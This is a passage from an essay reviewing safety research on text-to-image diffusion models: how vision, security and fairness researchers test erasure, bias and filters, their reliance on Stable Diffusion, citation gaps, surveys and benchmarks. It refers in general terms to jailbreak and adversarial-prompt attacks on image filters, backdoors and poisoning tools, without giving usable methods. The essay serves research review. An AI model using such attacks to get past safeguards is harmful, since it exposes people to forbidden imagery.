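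Attack researchers also value attacks that are hard to notice. Zhang and colleagues list making attacks less noticeable as an open problem and suggest having several language models write fluent prompts together. This goal is sensible for testing a filter, but it can draw attention away from simpler misuse, such as the plain requests that Grok fulfilled.

Vision researchers usually present a new method by comparing its scores with those of earlier methods. Zhang and colleagues describe scoring a safeguard on how well it suppresses the unwanted content, how well other prompts still work, and how good the pictures look. Shared scores make methods easy to rank, but they also encourage researchers to test what is easy to score. For example, the ESD study erased churches, parachutes and French horns because classifiers exist for the 1,000 categories in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled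 photographs.

Testing on harmless objects instead of harmful ones spares readers disturbing pictures, which is partly why RIATIG, an attack presented at CVPR in 2023, treated some everyday photographs as forbidden targets. But a method's success at removing French horns is weak evidence that it can also remove violence.

Fairness researchers ask who is harmed and how. Wan and colleagues criticise studies that never define bias or gender, or that treat skin tone as race and nationality as culture. They want researchers to explain how their own backgrounds may affect their judgement, and to involve the people a model depicts. They also distinguish diversity from inclusion, because a set of pictures can contain the right share of a group and still show its members in ways they find alienating.

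Practice falls short of these aims. Wan and colleagues report that 18 of the 36 papers they reviewed used classifiers to label people in the images, and their table lists 12 that used human annotators. Few of the studies asked users what they wanted. One that did, by Eddie Ungless and colleagues in 2023, studied how non-binary people would like models to depict them.

These priorities lead to different experiments on nudity. A vision paper on erasure typically counts exposed body parts in a model's pictures before and after an edit. A security paper is more likely to test whether a forbidden picture gets past a service's filters. Fairness researchers have studied whom the models sexualise. Ungless and colleagues examined sexual content in pictures of people who are not cisgender, and Susan Hao and colleagues measured whether pictures of women contain more harmful content than the prompts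 requested.

Ungless and colleagues also discussed how blocking words in prompts can remove some gender identities from generated pictures. Such a block would count as a false alarm in a security evaluation, but only if the test prompts included those words. Researchers would have to report false alarms by group to find out whether most of them affect one group.

### The same few test models

Despite these differences, the communities have relied heavily on the same model. The table by Zhang and colleagues lists Stable Diffusion for all 16 fairness papers and eight of the nine backdoor papers. None of the backdoor papers tested a commercial service.

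Researchers rely on Stable Diffusion more because its weights are open than because it is popular, since most methods for erasure, guidance and backdoors can't run without access to the weights. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* attributes the reliance to popularity, citing a statistics website's claim that Stable Diffusion had produced 80% of the AI images on the internet. Popularity can't be the whole explanation, because Midjourney also had millions of users and researchers tested it far less.

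Testing on the same model makes results easier to compare, but researchers can mistake that model's weakness for a general one. Zhang and colleagues reviewed tests of robustness, which check whether small changes to a prompt alter the picture. Nearly all the attacks in these tests targeted the text encoder, and few studies looked for weaknesses in the denoising process. An attack tuned to one text encoder may fail on a model that uses a different one.

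Defences have often addressed too narrow a range of attacks. Zhang and colleagues found only five that covered both openly harmful and adversarial prompts, and the adversarial prompts were mainly random noise words rather than fluent text from a language model.

### Who cites whom

Security and fairness researchers seem to read little of each other's work. None of the 114 references in Wan and colleagues' bias survey comes from IEEE S&P, USENIX Security or CCS, and Ma and colleagues' survey includes no FAccT or AIES papers among its 111 on diffusion models. The surveys' scopes explain part of this gap, since a bias survey has no need to cite jailbreak research and Ma and colleagues excluded work they considered non-technical.

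Only two of Wan and colleagues' 36 papers are also among the 111. One presents the early weight-editing method, which can update a fact or reduce a gender bias. The other, by Struppek, Kersting and colleagues, studies how look-alike letters change the culture shown in a picture. Ma and colleagues list it as an adversarial attack that needs no access to the model's weights, while Wan and colleagues list it as evidence of cultural bias. Both descriptions are correct, and a researcher who searched for only one could miss half of the related work.

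The counts also depend on how papers are classified. Ma and colleagues treat concept erasure as a defence against jailbreaks, although a developer may erase an artist's style because the artist objects, with no attacker involved. They also put protective perturbations under intellectual property, while the Nightshade researchers call their tool a poisoning attack.

### Surveys, benchmarks and audits

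By 2024 there were enough papers for several teams to write surveys. Wan and colleagues described theirs as the first extensive survey of bias in text-to-image models. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* claimed to be the first survey of attacks and defences. *Trustworthy Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* claimed to be the first comprehensive analysis of trustworthiness. It covered 98 papers and added privacy, factual accuracy and the ability to explain a model's output. Ma and colleagues list ten earlier surveys on large models, all from 2024. Only one, by Vu Tuan Truong and colleagues, was specifically about diffusion models. It covered adversarial attacks, backdoors and ways to find out whether a picture was in the training data.

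Among later surveys, Kim and Qi's from 2025 covers only concept erasure, while others are broader. The journal version of *Safety at Scale*, published in September 2025 in *Foundations and Trends in Privacy and Security*, added AI agents to its title. A 2026 survey of visual generation models by Liu, Zhang and colleagues covers both technical risks and governance.

Benchmarks have also broadened. HEIM, published at NeurIPS, compared 26 text-to-image models on 12 aspects, including bias, toxicity and performance in several languages. DoFaiR measures the conflict between diversity and historical accuracy, the problem that led Google to pause Gemini's generation of images of people. Zhang and colleagues found that most benchmarks for qualities other than performance still focused on fairness or factual accuracy, and that security and privacy had no systematic test. T2ISafety (CVPR, 2025), JailbreakDiffBench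 (ICCV, 2025) and BackdoorDM (2025) have since filled part of that gap.

Audits now cover many more models. *Stable Bias* compared three main systems in 2023, while Vice and colleagues tested 103 models in 2025 and Han and colleagues tested more than 200 in 2026. These larger audits can include the modified models that people download, but they rely on automated judgements because no team could examine the pictures from 200 models with the care that fairness researchers recommend.

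Researchers moved to newer architectures later. Neither transformers nor flow matching appears in the titles of Ma and colleagues' 111 diffusion papers. By 2026, tests on FLUX or Stable Diffusion 3 had become common in papers on debiasing, erasure and guided sampling, often alongside Stable Diffusion 1.4.

None of the 111 titles mentions video either, although Ma and colleagues include video generators in their definition of diffusion models. Image and video generation use closely related techniques. Text2Video-Zero, for example, uses Stable Diffusion to make short clips without training on video. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) shows that safety researchers have begun to study misuse of video models, but one paper is not enough to show a trend. Methods designed for single images may miss harm that appears only across frames, such as a sequence of individually harmless poses that together show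 an assault.

### Work that the counts miss

Company research is probably the largest gap. Developers test their models before release, tune their filters and investigate abuse, but they publish only some of the results, often outside conferences. OpenAI described safeguards for DALL-E 3 in a system card, a document that accompanies a model's release. A count of conference papers leaves out such documents, even when they contain the only public information about a widely used service.

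Companies also have data that outside researchers lack, including how many users try to make forbidden images, how often they succeed and whom the filters wrongly refuse. Academic researchers can measure how often an attack succeeds in tests, but only the company can tell whether anyone has used it. Publishing this data could help attackers or damage the company's reputation, so a company may have done safety research without publishing it.

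Published surveys also leave out other work. Zhang and colleagues excluded preprints, papers not in English and papers shorter than four pages. The surveys also include few failed attempts, because researchers rarely write papers about an erasure method that didn't work or an attack that a service resisted. The literature may therefore make both attacks and defences look more successful than they are.
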